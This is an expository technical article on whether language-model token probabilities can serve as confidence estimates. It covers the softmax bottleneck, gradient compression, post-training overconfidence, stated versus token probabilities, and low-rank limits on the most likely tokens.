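The gain from using a mixture of softmaxes is weaker evidence for the softmax bottleneck hypothesis than it seems. In *On the Softmax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models*, Parthiban, Mao and Inkpen (2021) built output functions with many different ranks and found only a weak correlation between rank and perplexity. A high rank was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better model, so the mixture may help for some other reason.

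### When two likely words are far apart

One candidate for that reason is the geometry of the rows. Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, start from a sentence about a jester who has to choose between bowing first to a woman and bowing first to a king. The sentence breaks off just before it names the jester's choice, so "woman" and "king" are both good continuations. Rows for related words tend to form a parallelogram:

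$$w_{\text{king}} + w_{\text{woman}} = w_{\text{queen}} + w_{\text{man}}$$

If this relation holds exactly, the logits satisfy the same equation in every context, so "king" and "woman" cannot both have higher logits than "queen" and "man". The three-token example is a special case in which the two middle words coincide. A larger hidden state would not remove the problem as long as the rows keep this relation.

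To test the idea, Chang and McCallum fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on sentences that left the choice between two words open, keeping the rows of the output layer fixed. When the two words lay at opposite corners of a parallelogram, the ordinary output layer had a validation perplexity of 2.30, compared with 1.75 for a mixture of softmaxes. As the geometric account predicts, the gap was smaller for neighbouring corners, such as "king" and "queen", at 2.11 compared with 1.87.

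In one of the sentences, the writer has been to Paris and Germany and loves one of the places more. The ordinary model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.893, "France" 0.045 and "Germany" 0.033. An improved mixture gave "Paris" 0.544 and "Germany" 0.389. This is the most worrying case for anyone who reads a token probability as confidence, because the ordinary model gave "Paris" 89% although the context supports either answer.

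The rows formed only an approximate parallelogram, so they did not strictly force that result. If the parallelogram were exact, the probabilities of "France" and "Berlin" would have the same product as those of "Paris" and "Germany", about 0.029. But "France" had a probability of 0.045, and "Berlin" was among the tokens outside the top three, which shared the remaining 0.029, so the product was at most 0.0013. Chang and McCallum acknowledge that an approximate relation leaves room for the right ranking in principle, and suggest that models may fail to learn the hidden state that achieves it. On that reading, the problem lies partly in training and partly in an output layer that makes the right answer hard to reach.

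Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that larger models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks*, Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023) let GPT-2 use a separate vector to score words already in the context, which lowered its perplexity. They also report that GPT-3.5 had not completely overcome the bottleneck. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and these experiments don't show how often current models fail this way.

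### Errors among unlikely tokens

Finlayson and colleagues look at the other end of the distribution, the unlikely tokens. They wanted to explain why text improves when the decoder excludes these tokens from sampling. Top-k sampling, for example, keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold, such as 95%.

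Their theorem starts from a limit on how far the model can underestimate any token. Suppose no logprob is too low by more than $\delta$. Every token then keeps at least a fraction $e^{-\delta}$ of its true probability. Whatever the model adds to token $i$ it must take from the others, so

$$\hat p_i - p_i^* = \sum_{k \ne i} (p_k^* - \hat p_k) \le (1 - e^{-\delta})\,(1 - p_i^*) \le 1 - e^{-\delta}$$

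If $\delta$ is 0.1, no token can gain more than 0.095 in probability. Every token that remains after a decoder drops those below that threshold therefore has a true probability above zero.

Rearranging the middle part of the inequality gives a lower limit on the true probability:

$$p_i^* \ge \frac{\hat p_i - (1 - e^{-\delta})}{e^{-\delta}}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, a token that the model puts at 97% has a true probability of at least 96.7%, but a token at 10% might have a true probability of only 0.5%, and one at 5% might be impossible. The same error in logprobs barely affects a dominant token but can account for almost all of a rare token's probability. Small errors also accumulate during sampling. If impossible tokens together get 1% of the probability at each step, a 100-token answer has a 63% chance of including at least one.

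A threshold can remove valid tokens along with invalid ones. In the last row of the three-token table, the model underestimates the second token's log probability by 0.63 nats, so the safe threshold is 0.46. This removes the third token, which should never occur, but also the second, which should occur half the time.

The theorem applies to errors from any source, so it doesn't show that the output layer causes them. It also depends on $\delta$, which nobody knows for a real model, so in practice people tune it. The limit concerns the true probability of the next token in text, not whether the text is true.

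Finlayson and colleagues account for the output layer directly with the condition $W^\top \hat p = W^\top p^*$, where $W$ is the layer's weight matrix, $\hat p$ is the model's distribution and $p^*$ is the true one. Many distributions may satisfy this condition for a given $\hat p$, and $p^*$ should be one of them. The method, basis-aware sampling, checks whether any of these distributions gives a token zero probability without raising another token's probability by more than a factor of $e^\delta$. If none does, the token must have a nonzero true probability, and the decoder may sample it.

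The method separates tokens that have identical probabilities in the three-token model's uniform output. Candidates must have $p_1 = p_3$. If the largest allowed factor is 1.9, no candidate can give a token a probability above 0.633. The distribution (0.5, 0, 0.5) is a valid candidate, so the second token might be impossible and the decoder rejects it. If the first token had zero probability, the third would too, and the second would need a probability of 1, which is over the limit. The decoder therefore accepts the first and third tokens. In Finlayson and colleagues' example, the method accepts a token with a probability of 17% and rejects one with 33%.

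Similarly, when GPT-2 XL continues the word "Taylor", the method rejects the fragment "Sw", which has a probability of 0.22%, but accepts "Hanson", which has 0.17%. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that "Sw" gets its probability because its row points in nearly the same direction as the row for "Swift", the most likely continuation. If so, part of the 0.22% comes from the similarity of the two rows and not from anything the model learned about people called Taylor.

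The practical gains were modest. When the decoder stayed close to the most likely tokens, the method improved a score for similarity to human text by about two to three points for all four sizes of GPT-2. At ordinary settings, no sampling method was consistently best, and human raters preferred the new method only narrowly. Adding more of the output layer's constraints improved the score, which is some evidence that the bottleneck causes part of the error. But the method only determines whether a token is possible. It doesn't supply a corrected probability that a developer could use as confidence. It also assumes that the network has found the best hidden state, and the Paris example shows that this assumption can fail.

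### Effects on training

The output layer may also affect what a model learns. Some of the early evidence comes from small models that get worse late in training. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, studied Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from throughout training. In models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss eventually began to rise again. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at its final one.

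The decline coincided with a change in the output layer. In the smaller models, the strengths of the layer's independent directions (its singular values) slowly evened out and then abruptly collapsed, leaving one direction dominant. Godey and colleagues also froze several trained models and fitted new output layers of restricted rank to them. Performance worsened noticeably when the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. This suggests that the probabilities of narrow models are less trustworthy, and that the rank of the output layer is not a major limit for wider ones. However, the evidence linking the collapse to the decline is correlational, and the researchers did not measure calibration.

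Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, argue that wide models have a problem too, because the output layer compresses the training signal. For each context, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the observed ones. It shows how each logit should change. Backpropagation, the procedure that carries this signal back through the network, multiplies it by the output layer:

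$$g_h = W^\top g_z$$

Here $g_z$ has one number per token and $g_h$ has only $d$, so any part of $g_z$ that $W^\top$ maps to zero never reaches the earlier layers. In the three-token model, an extreme case, the average error at the uniform distribution is (−0.117, 0.233, −0.117), but the hidden state receives −0.117 + 0 + 0.117 = 0. The layers before the output layer therefore get no signal to change, even though every probability is wrong.

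Godey and Artzi measured the loss of signal in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, and found that the lost part of the gradient has 95–99% of the full gradient's length. The surviving part still has about 14–31% of the full length, rather than 1–5%, because the two parts are perpendicular and so their squared lengths add up. This agrees with the cosine similarity of 0.1 to 0.3 that they report between the full gradient and the surviving part.

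To see whether this harms training, they trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. The models shared the same network, with hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, but the rank of the output layer varied from 32 to 4,096. The full-rank model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after only 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the data. Average benchmark scores rose from 42.0 at rank 32 to 50.4 at rank 1,024 and 50.8 at rank 4,096, so most of the gain came at ranks well below those of current large models.

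A second experiment used an artificial language, SpamLang, in which every text repeats one randomly chosen symbol. Two dimensions are enough to represent the solution, since even a very low rank lets a model give its top token almost any probability. Yet the language became harder for a model with $d = 576$ to learn as the vocabulary grew from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. At the largest size, no learning rate that Godey and Artzi tried led to proper convergence. They conclude that the compressed gradient can make even a trivial pattern unlearnable.

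In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) disputes both interpretations. Lowering the rank of the output layer restricts both the predictions and the gradient, so it is unclear from the 2-billion-parameter models which restriction caused the damage. Murugan separated the two in a model with 2.26 million parameters. Halving the rank of the returned gradient alone raised the loss by 0.059 nats, compared with 0.180 for halving the rank of the output layer itself. The part of the gradient that doesn't reach the hidden state is also useful because it still trains the output layer. Removing it from that layer's updates in an even smaller model raised the loss by 0.63 nats.

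In SpamLang, a text of 64 identical symbols gives the model only one independent example. At the largest vocabulary, each symbol's roughly 300 occurrences came from only about five texts on average. Murugan tested the effect of this repetition with a related task in which the model had to learn a fixed partner for each symbol. The model reached 100% accuracy with 128 one-symbol texts per symbol, but only 26.6% with two texts of 64 repetitions each, although the number of training positions was the same. The lack of independent examples is therefore a convincing alternative explanation for the SpamLang failure. The comparison of the two kinds of restriction is less conclusive for large models, since Murugan's model was about a thousand times smaller than Godey and Artzi's.

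Even if the gradient problem proves serious at scale, it could slow a model's learning without distorting its confidence. If a weak training signal leaves the model knowing less, a low probability correctly reflects what it knows. The compressed signal would distort confidence only if it pushed probability toward the wrong tokens. Godey and Artzi give a hint of this in GPT-2, using the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." When the correct next token is "1907", the compressed gradient also favours nearby years and unrelated fragments such as "metry". When it is "May", the gradient also favours other months, as well as "Might" and "Shall". Later training examples may cancel these side effects, and Godey and Artzi did not test whether any survive in the finished model's probabilities.

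## The view that token probabilities answer a different question

The first two views both assume that a model with good knowledge and an unrestricted output layer would give each answer a probability equal to its chance of being true. Wagner and Abend reject this assumption in a position paper first posted in May 2025 and accepted at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They argue that a token probability can fit the training objective exactly and still be the wrong number to read as confidence.

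### One coin and three targets

Wagner and Abend distinguish three things a token probability could estimate. The first is how often text continues with that token, which is what a base model learns to predict. The second is which response is best, which matters to a user who asks a question and receives one answer. The third is how likely an event is.

Their example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time, and that writers who describe a toss mention heads 80% of the time. An ideal model would then give "heads" a different probability for each target:

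| Target | Question | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|
| Text | How often does text continue with "heads" here? | 0.80 |
| Response | Which guess is most likely to be right? | 1.00 |
| Event | How likely is the coin to land heads? | 0.60 |

The second row follows from the improper scoring rule described earlier, because a model that earns a point only for a correct guess does best by always guessing heads.

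A small change to the prompt can change what a token's probability should match. The probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" should match how often writers continue the phrase with "are". If the prompt instead quotes the phrase and asks which word is most likely to follow, the probability of "are" should be close to 1, provided "are" is the most common continuation. Wagner and Abend criticize earlier research that treated a gap between these two probabilities as a flaw in the model.

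### Why overconfidence might not be an error

Their argument about confidence has four steps:

1. Post-training rewards a model for the answers it gives, and not for how it spreads probability over the possible answers.
2. The way to earn the most reward is to put all the probability on the answer most likely to be right.
3. An answer's token probability will therefore exceed its chance of being right whenever that chance is below 1.
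4. Calibration requires the two to be equal, so a test of calibration holds the model to a standard that its training never set. Wagner and Abend call this a "category error".

The first step describes training with rewards but not supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, because that stage keeps the cross-entropy loss. Wagner and Abend point out that the examples may be best guesses. If a hundred experts each consider an answer 70% likely, all hundred will write it down, and a model that matches their frequencies will give it a probability of 1. But if the writers know the answers and the model can't distinguish the right candidate, the same loss pushes the model toward 70%. The three versions of Mistral 7B discussed earlier fit this second case, since preference training badly damaged calibration and imitating example conversations did not.

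The second step holds exactly only if nothing except reward counts. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier distribution, as Wagner and Abend acknowledge. Let $p_0(y)$ be the earlier probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ its average reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. With the usual form of the penalty, the best compromise is

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

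Suppose that a question has two possible answers, a correct one earns one point, and the model was calibrated before this training. With $\beta = 0.2$, the probability of the leading answer changes as follows:

| Chance that the leading answer is right | Probability with the penalty | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.998 | 1 |

The model becomes overconfident in all three cases, as the argument predicts. But with the penalty, the probabilities stay in the right order, so they still indicate which answers are safer. The calculation is idealized, and a later section covers what real post-training does.

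The last step may mean that the training isn't at fault, but it doesn't help a developer who accepts every answer with a token probability above 90%, and it doesn't justify concentrating probability on the wrong answer. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B statistics on hospital staff that imply a 14.6% chance of burnout and a 10.5% chance of anxiety for a worker named Sam. In a multiple-choice question about the chance of anxiety, the model assigned the correct option, 11%, a token probability of 99.96%. When it had to complete a sentence naming Sam's most likely condition, it assigned "anxiety" 99.08%. The best response was "burnout", so this probability fits neither the response target nor the event target. They found similar failures in all ten open-weight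 models they tested, although the models usually answered the multiple-choice versions correctly.

### When the targets coincide

Wagner and Abend treat a text as the work of an imagined writer with beliefs and goals. When the writer predicts an outcome without having seen it, the text probability equals the event probability if two conditions hold. The writer's belief must be correct, which for the biased coin means thinking heads is 60% likely. The writer must also report that belief faithfully, which here means writing "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" 40%. People who want to be right have no reason to do this. The two probabilities could still agree by coincidence, but Wagner and Abend see no general reason to expect it.

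A writer who saw the outcome can more easily report it faithfully. If witnesses always report what they saw, their reports will contain "heads" as often as the coin lands heads. The frequencies stop matching when people leave out the obvious. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased toward describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

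The case of the witness may also explain a result that seems to count against their argument. They expect a question to call for the best response, yet base models were well calibrated on exam and trivia questions in the tests described earlier. This is probably because most published answers to such questions come from people who knew the answer or had looked it up. Such answers are more like reports than guesses, so how often an answer appears in text is close to how often it is true.

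When writers are wrong or divided, the frequency of an answer can overstate or understate how likely it is to be true. Wagner and Abend use a survey in which about 10% of American adults thought the Earth was flat. A model that matched this population would say the Earth is flat in one conversation out of ten, although the evidence leaves no such doubt. By contrast, if 101 judges make independent mistakes and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time, so an answer that only 60% of them give may be almost certain.

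### How wording and text frequency change the probability

Even when a model's beliefs are correct, its most probable string can be a wrong answer, because the right answer's probability is split between several wordings. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" 0.25, "It's Canberra" 0.20, "The capital is Canberra" 0.15 and "Sydney" 0.30. Its total for Canberra is 0.60, twice its total for Sydney, but the most probable string is "Sydney".

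Formatting can also split the probability, so looking up only the plain word can miss some of it. Mondal and colleagues measured how much probability fell outside the continuations they had listed as valid. On dice questions it was at most 2% for every model. On the medical statistics it averaged 25% for Mistral Small, which tended to put the diagnosis in bold and so began with asterisks instead of a letter.

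Grouping answers by meaning works in simple cases, but Wagner and Abend note that it is unclear how to group an answer such as "probably heads", which names an outcome and expresses doubt about it. Longer answers may make several claims, and then no single grouping fits.

Another influence is how common the answer is as text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with tasks that have exactly one correct answer. One task was to decode a message in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When the task was to reverse a list of words, accuracy fell from 97% for likely answers to 53% for unlikely answers.

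They explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the answer is in general. If the model could apply the code without error, only one answer would fit and the second factor would not matter. Suppose instead that the correct but rare answer has a fit of 0.9, while a wrong answer that is a hundred times as common has a fit of 0.05. Multiplying fit by relative frequency gives weights of 0.9 and 5, so the correct answer has a probability of only 15%. In one test, GPT-4 turned "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users" into a sentence about Annabeth and "Prophetic Users".

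Training a model to reason before it answers reduced the problem but did not remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Both studies measured accuracy rather than token probabilities, and their models are now old. But they show that the frequency of a text can determine which answer a model gives, even where frequency should be irrelevant.

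### Coins, dice and cards

Games of chance make it possible to compare a token probability with a known event probability. Besides the coin flip described earlier, Toney-Wails and Wails used nine other prompts, such as rolling a die or picking a playing card. Each prompt had a plain version and one that asked for a fair or random outcome. They drew five samples per version from GPT-4.1 and from DeepSeek's chat model. The table shows the average probability of the chosen token, followed by the entropy in nats, for the versions that asked for fairness or randomness:

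| Prompt | Theory | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.50; 0.69 | 0.999; 0.01 | 0.998; 0.01 |
| Six-sided die | 0.17; 1.79 | 0.92; 0.31 | 0.59; 0.80 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.33; 1.10 | 0.50; 0.46 | 0.98; 0.10 |
| Playing card | 0.02; 3.95 | 0.13; 2.42 | 0.99; 0.04 |

Every reply was a possible outcome, but the entropies were more than 30% off in all ten scenarios. Asking for randomness sometimes helped. When GPT-4.1 picked a Shakespeare play, the request lowered the average probability of its choice from 0.66 to 0.20, though an even choice would give each play less than 0.03. But when DeepSeek picked a playing card, the same request raised the probability of its choice from about 0.6 to 0.99.

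The entropies are probably slightly too low, because the interfaces return only the 20 most likely tokens and some answers take several tokens. One DeepSeek result is also hard to reconcile with the samples. On the plain die prompt, DeepSeek answered four in all five samples, although its chosen number had an average probability of only about 0.3. At that probability, five fours would occur about once in 400 sets of five samples, so the reported probabilities may not be the ones the system sampled from.

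The coin result supports Wagner and Abend only in part. A fair coin has no best guess, so a model that always picks heads does as well as any other. The response target is therefore consistent with a probability of 1 but doesn't explain it, and the preference for heads must have another source, such as the training text. In follow-up conversations, both models could describe the correct distributions, so the results don't show that they misunderstood chance.

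Token probabilities also depend on the form of the prompt. When Mondal and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a prompt that described a fair die and stopped just before the result, the model spread its probability almost evenly over the six faces. Mentioning an earlier, independent roll distorted this distribution.

### Asking the model to state the probability

Wagner and Abend propose that models write event probabilities in their text, unless developers train a separate estimator. They call this second-order prediction because the model predicts a distribution instead of an outcome. It removes the conflict between the response and event targets. For the question "How likely is heads?", the best response is "60%", and a model can give that text a token probability of 1 without being overconfident about the coin.

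Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) compared the two approaches in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told GPT-4o to produce A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. They measured errors by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions. Over five such tasks, the average error was 0.52 for sampling and 0.03 for description.

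Since the prompts contained the target distribution, the model could have produced the descriptions by copying. A test on 100 questions from American opinion surveys avoids this problem. Combining the answers of 100 simulated respondents gave an error of 0.46, while asking once for the distribution of opinion gave 0.22. The model had information that its sampled answers did not reflect, though an error of 0.22 is still large. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) similarly reports that models could judge whether a set of coin flips matched a given bias but could not produce flips that matched it.

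In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) removed the probabilities from 80 published Bayesian networks, in fields from medicine to finance, and had language models fill them in. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, such as smoking and lung cancer. Each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the variables that influence it.

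Token probabilities did worse than every other method, even a random number generator. Stated probabilities beat the best simple baseline, which gave every state the same probability, for all the models that did not use extended reasoning. They worked best when the researchers asked about each state separately and rescaled the replies to sum to one. The networks were public, so the models may have seen some of the numbers in training.

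The poor result for token probabilities says less about what the models knew than it seems to. To obtain them, Nafar and colleagues asked for only the most probable state, which is a request for the best response. Their measure of error, Kullback–Leibler divergence, also punishes concentrated answers severely:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ the estimate. If the truth is 70% and 30%, the errors in nats are:

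| Estimate | Error |
|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.08 |
| Two random numbers scaled to sum to one, on average | 0.28 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.78 |
| 100% and 0%, with the zero replaced by $10^{-8}$ | 4.9 |

A model that correctly picks the likelier state and concentrates its probability on it does worse than random numbers on this measure. The last row matters because Nafar and colleagues gave zero probability to any state missing from the 20 tokens that the interface returned, and then replaced zeros with $10^{-8}$. A state was missing in 12% of cases for GPT-4o. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using the probability of a best guess as an event probability, but it doesn't test whether that probability helps to identify wrong guesses.

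Wagner and Abend admit that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated. A short text can also convey only a coarse distribution, and listing every option becomes impractical for long outputs such as stories. They regard these as limits of current models, which better training could reduce. By contrast, they say that removing a bias toward heads from the token probabilities would require changing the training data or the loss. That contrast is too sharp, because fitting a temperature can often correct token probabilities without retraining.

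Stated probabilities do not always do better in practice. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that either kind can be better calibrated. In the medical exam study described earlier, token probability separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence in all nine models, and *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that stated confidence performed worse under stricter evaluation while token probabilities held steady. These studies tested confidence that the model's own answer was right, while the Bayesian networks required a distribution over events. Present evidence favors stated probabilities for the second task, but they may not be the better choice for the first.

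### A useful link without a guarantee

The main reply to Wagner and Abend is that a number can be useful for a purpose nobody designed it for. Badly calibrated probabilities can still rank right answers above wrong ones. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested this in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, using 14 chat models, five sets of multiple-choice questions and two phrasings of the prompt. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not better calibrated. But the token probabilities of more accurate models tended to be better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.83 across models. The average AUROC, a measure of this ranking, was 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model, and 0.52 for Falcon 7B, the least accurate. The models had evidently not fully learned to put all their probability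 on their best guess, because a model that had would give all its answers the same probability and score 0.5.

Nothing guarantees this link, for the reason Wagner and Abend give, and its strength can vary between models with similar accuracy. Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 69% and 67% of the questions correctly, but their AUROCs were 0.62 and 0.76. So a developer can't infer from a model's accuracy how well its token probabilities will flag errors, and has to measure this on labelled examples of the task.

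## How much error the low-rank output layer causes

The rank argument shows that a model must get some distributions wrong if the true ones vary in enough ways. It doesn't show which probabilities are wrong or by how much, and this is the first point on which the three views disagree. An error in the top token's probability would directly affect a developer who sets a threshold on it, but an error among tokens that the model almost never writes would hardly affect them.

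### Two dimensions are enough for the top token

Godey and Artzi, who argue that the output layer harms training, also prove that it barely restricts the top token. Their construction needs a hidden state of only two numbers. Place the rows of all $V$ tokens at different points on a circle of radius 1, and let the hidden state be a multiple of the row of the token that should come first:

$$h = \alpha\, w_{\text{top}}, \qquad \alpha \ge 0$$

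Each token's logit is then $\alpha$ times the cosine of the angle between its row and the top token's row. The cosine is 1 for the top token and smaller for every other token, so the top token has the highest probability whenever $\alpha$ is positive. At $\alpha = 0$ every token has a probability of $1/V$, the lowest possible for a top token. As $\alpha$ grows, the top token's probability rises continuously toward 1, so the same rows can produce any top probability between $1/V$ and 1 in every context.

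With four tokens, the rows can be (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A hidden state of $(\alpha, 0)$, with $\alpha$ positive, makes the first token the most probable and gives logits of $\alpha$, 0, $-\alpha$ and 0. For that token to have a probability of 0.70, $\alpha$ must be 1.63, which fixes the other three probabilities at 0.137, 0.027 and 0.137.

A hidden state that points slightly away from the top token's row allows one more choice. Opposite tokens always have logits that sum to zero, so

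$$p_1\,p_3 = p_2\,p_4$$

If the first token has a probability of 0.70, the second could have 0.25, which leaves 0.013 for the third and 0.037 for the fourth. But no hidden state gives 0.70 to the first token and 0.10 to each of the others, because the product of the first and third probabilities must equal the product of the second and fourth, and here the products would be 0.07 and 0.01.

The proof shows that a hidden state with the right top probability exists. Training may still settle on a different one, because the loss depends on all the probabilities at once. By the condition $W^\top \hat p = W^\top p^*$ from the discussion of the bottleneck, the best fit has to match only $p_1 - p_3$ and $p_2 - p_4$:

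| True probabilities | Best fit | True entropy | Entropy of best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.30, 0, 0 | 0.70, 0.30, 0, 0 (in the limit) | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.64, 0.16, 0.04, 0.16 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.70, 0, 0.30, 0 | 0.49, 0.21, 0.09, 0.21 | 0.61 | 1.22 |

In the last row, the two likely tokens lie on opposite sides of the circle. The model could have output 0.70 for the first token, but that would have raised its average loss from 1.22 to 1.34 nats. So the top probability is reliable only if the output layer can also fit the probabilities of the other likely tokens.

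Two dimensions would not be enough in practice. If 50,000 tokens were spaced evenly on the circle, the cosine between nearest neighbours would differ from 1 by about eight billionths, and a top probability of 0.70 would require an $\alpha$ of roughly 200 million. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so $\alpha$ doesn't have to be so large.

### Tokens that can never come first

Placing the rows on a circle lets any token have the highest logit, because every row is a corner of the shape the rows form. A row inside that shape is a weighted average of the corner rows, so its logit is the same weighted average of their logits and can never be higher than all of them. In the three-token example from the discussion of the bottleneck, the middle token's row lay halfway between the other two, so its logit could never exceed both of theirs.

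By 2020, researchers had reported that some tokens in small language models could never rank first. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched for such tokens in 150 public models (143 translation models and seven language models). For each token, they first ran a fast search for a hidden state that would rank it first. If that failed, they used a slower linear programming method that either found such a state or proved that none existed. Thirteen translation models had tokens that could never rank first, and none of the language models did. The affected tokens were rare and mostly noise, such as fragments that hardly occur in real text, so Grivas and colleagues concluded that most practitioners need not worry about them.

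A narrow output layer restricts the order of the tokens below the first more than it restricts which token comes first. With four tokens and two dimensions, a model can produce at most 12 of the 24 possible orders, whatever the rows of the output matrix are. A developer who uses the second or third choice as a fallback therefore relies on the more restricted part of the ranking.

### Several likely tokens at once

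On a circle, two tokens can share nearly all the probability only if they are neighbours. Four dimensions remove this restriction for every pair. Give the token at angle $\theta$ the row $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta)$. For two tokens at angles $a$ and $b$, some hidden state produces the logits

$$z(\theta) = -c\,\big(1 - \cos(\theta - a)\big)\big(1 - \cos(\theta - b)\big)$$

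up to a constant that the softmax ignores, because the product expands into the four functions in the row. The product is zero at $a$ and $b$ and positive everywhere else, so the two tokens tie for first place. Raising $c$ brings each of them as close to 0.5 as desired, and a small further change to the hidden state makes the split uneven.

In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) prove that the hidden state needs at least $2k$ numbers for a model to be able to split the probability equally among any $k$ tokens, and that $2k$ is enough if the output layer's rows are ideally placed. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers could then handle any set of 2,048 tokens. Real networks don't place their rows ideally or compute exactly the right hidden state. With random rows and an allowance for small errors, Zucchet and colleagues find that the hidden state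 must be larger by a further factor of about $\log(V/k)$.

In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) similarly show that even a random output layer can produce accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. They prove this by picking a hidden state that gives those tokens identical logits, then showing that every other token very probably has a lower logit. They support the result with experiments on random and trained matrices, and also derive an upper limit on how many probabilities any trained output layer can specify.

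A simplified calculation gives an idea of the numbers. Suppose the entries of the rows are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The shortest hidden state that gives each of $k$ chosen tokens a logit of 1 has a squared length of about $k/(d-k)$. The logit of any other token is then a normal variable with that variance, and the largest of $V$ such logits is about $\sqrt{2\ln V \cdot k/(d-k)}$. This stays below 1 as long as

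$$k < \frac{d}{1 + 2\ln V}$$

For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the limit is about 180 tokens. Within that limit, multiplying the hidden state by a large number removes almost all probability from the other tokens, and a small adjustment sets the proportions among the chosen ones. The figure of 180 is a rough estimate for random rows, not Basri and Jacobs's bound, but it is far above the handful of serious candidates in most contexts.

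The estimate is probably optimistic for the sets of tokens that matter most. The good continuations of a sentence are often related words, and guarantees about randomly chosen sets don't cover those. The "king" and "queen" parallelogram has only four words, yet it causes errors at any width.

### A network that fails rarely but completely

Even where a suitable hidden state exists, a network has to learn to produce it. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* points out that Basri and Jacobs's solution requires inverting a different matrix for each set of top tokens, which a trained network is unlikely to do. The post describes a small network that learned a simpler way to spread probability evenly over a given set of tokens, using a hidden state much narrower than the vocabulary.

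The network gave each token a code, a random-looking selection of positions in the hidden state. For a given set of tokens, it switched on every position in at least one of their codes. A token's logit depended on how many of its positions were on. Tokens in the set had all of their positions on, so they shared the top logit. Computer scientists call this a Bloom filter, a data structure that never leaves out a member of the set but occasionally includes a nonmember whose positions all happen to be on.

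Suppose the hidden state has 300 positions, each token's code uses 20 of them, and the set has 10 tokens. Together, those tokens turn on about half the positions. The chance that a given token outside the set has all 20 of its positions on is about one in two million, but with 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, this happens to at least one outside token for roughly 3% of sets. That token then receives about the same probability as each token in the set, around 9%.

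The trained network's results also fell into two separate groups. Usually nearly all the probability went to the right tokens, but in rare cases a wrong token received as much probability as a right one, and nothing in the output distinguished them. If language models had errors of this kind, an average over many contexts would look excellent and hide the few in which a wrong token looked like a serious candidate. The post presents no evidence that language models have such errors, and its network is far simpler than a language model.

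### Pythia compared with its training data

A more direct test compares a real model with the frequencies it was trained to match. Izzo did this with the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public training text. Izzo found every occurrence of a given context in the training text and counted how often each token came next. A model with no restrictions would minimize its training loss by predicting these frequencies. The measure of error was again total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1.

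Izzo drew about 84,000 contexts spread over different lengths and frequencies, because a random sample would have consisted almost entirely of long contexts that occur once. A fifth of them had an error of at most 0.0056, which is nearly a perfect match. The error generally fell with model size and training, but it stayed close to 1 for many contexts even in the largest models.

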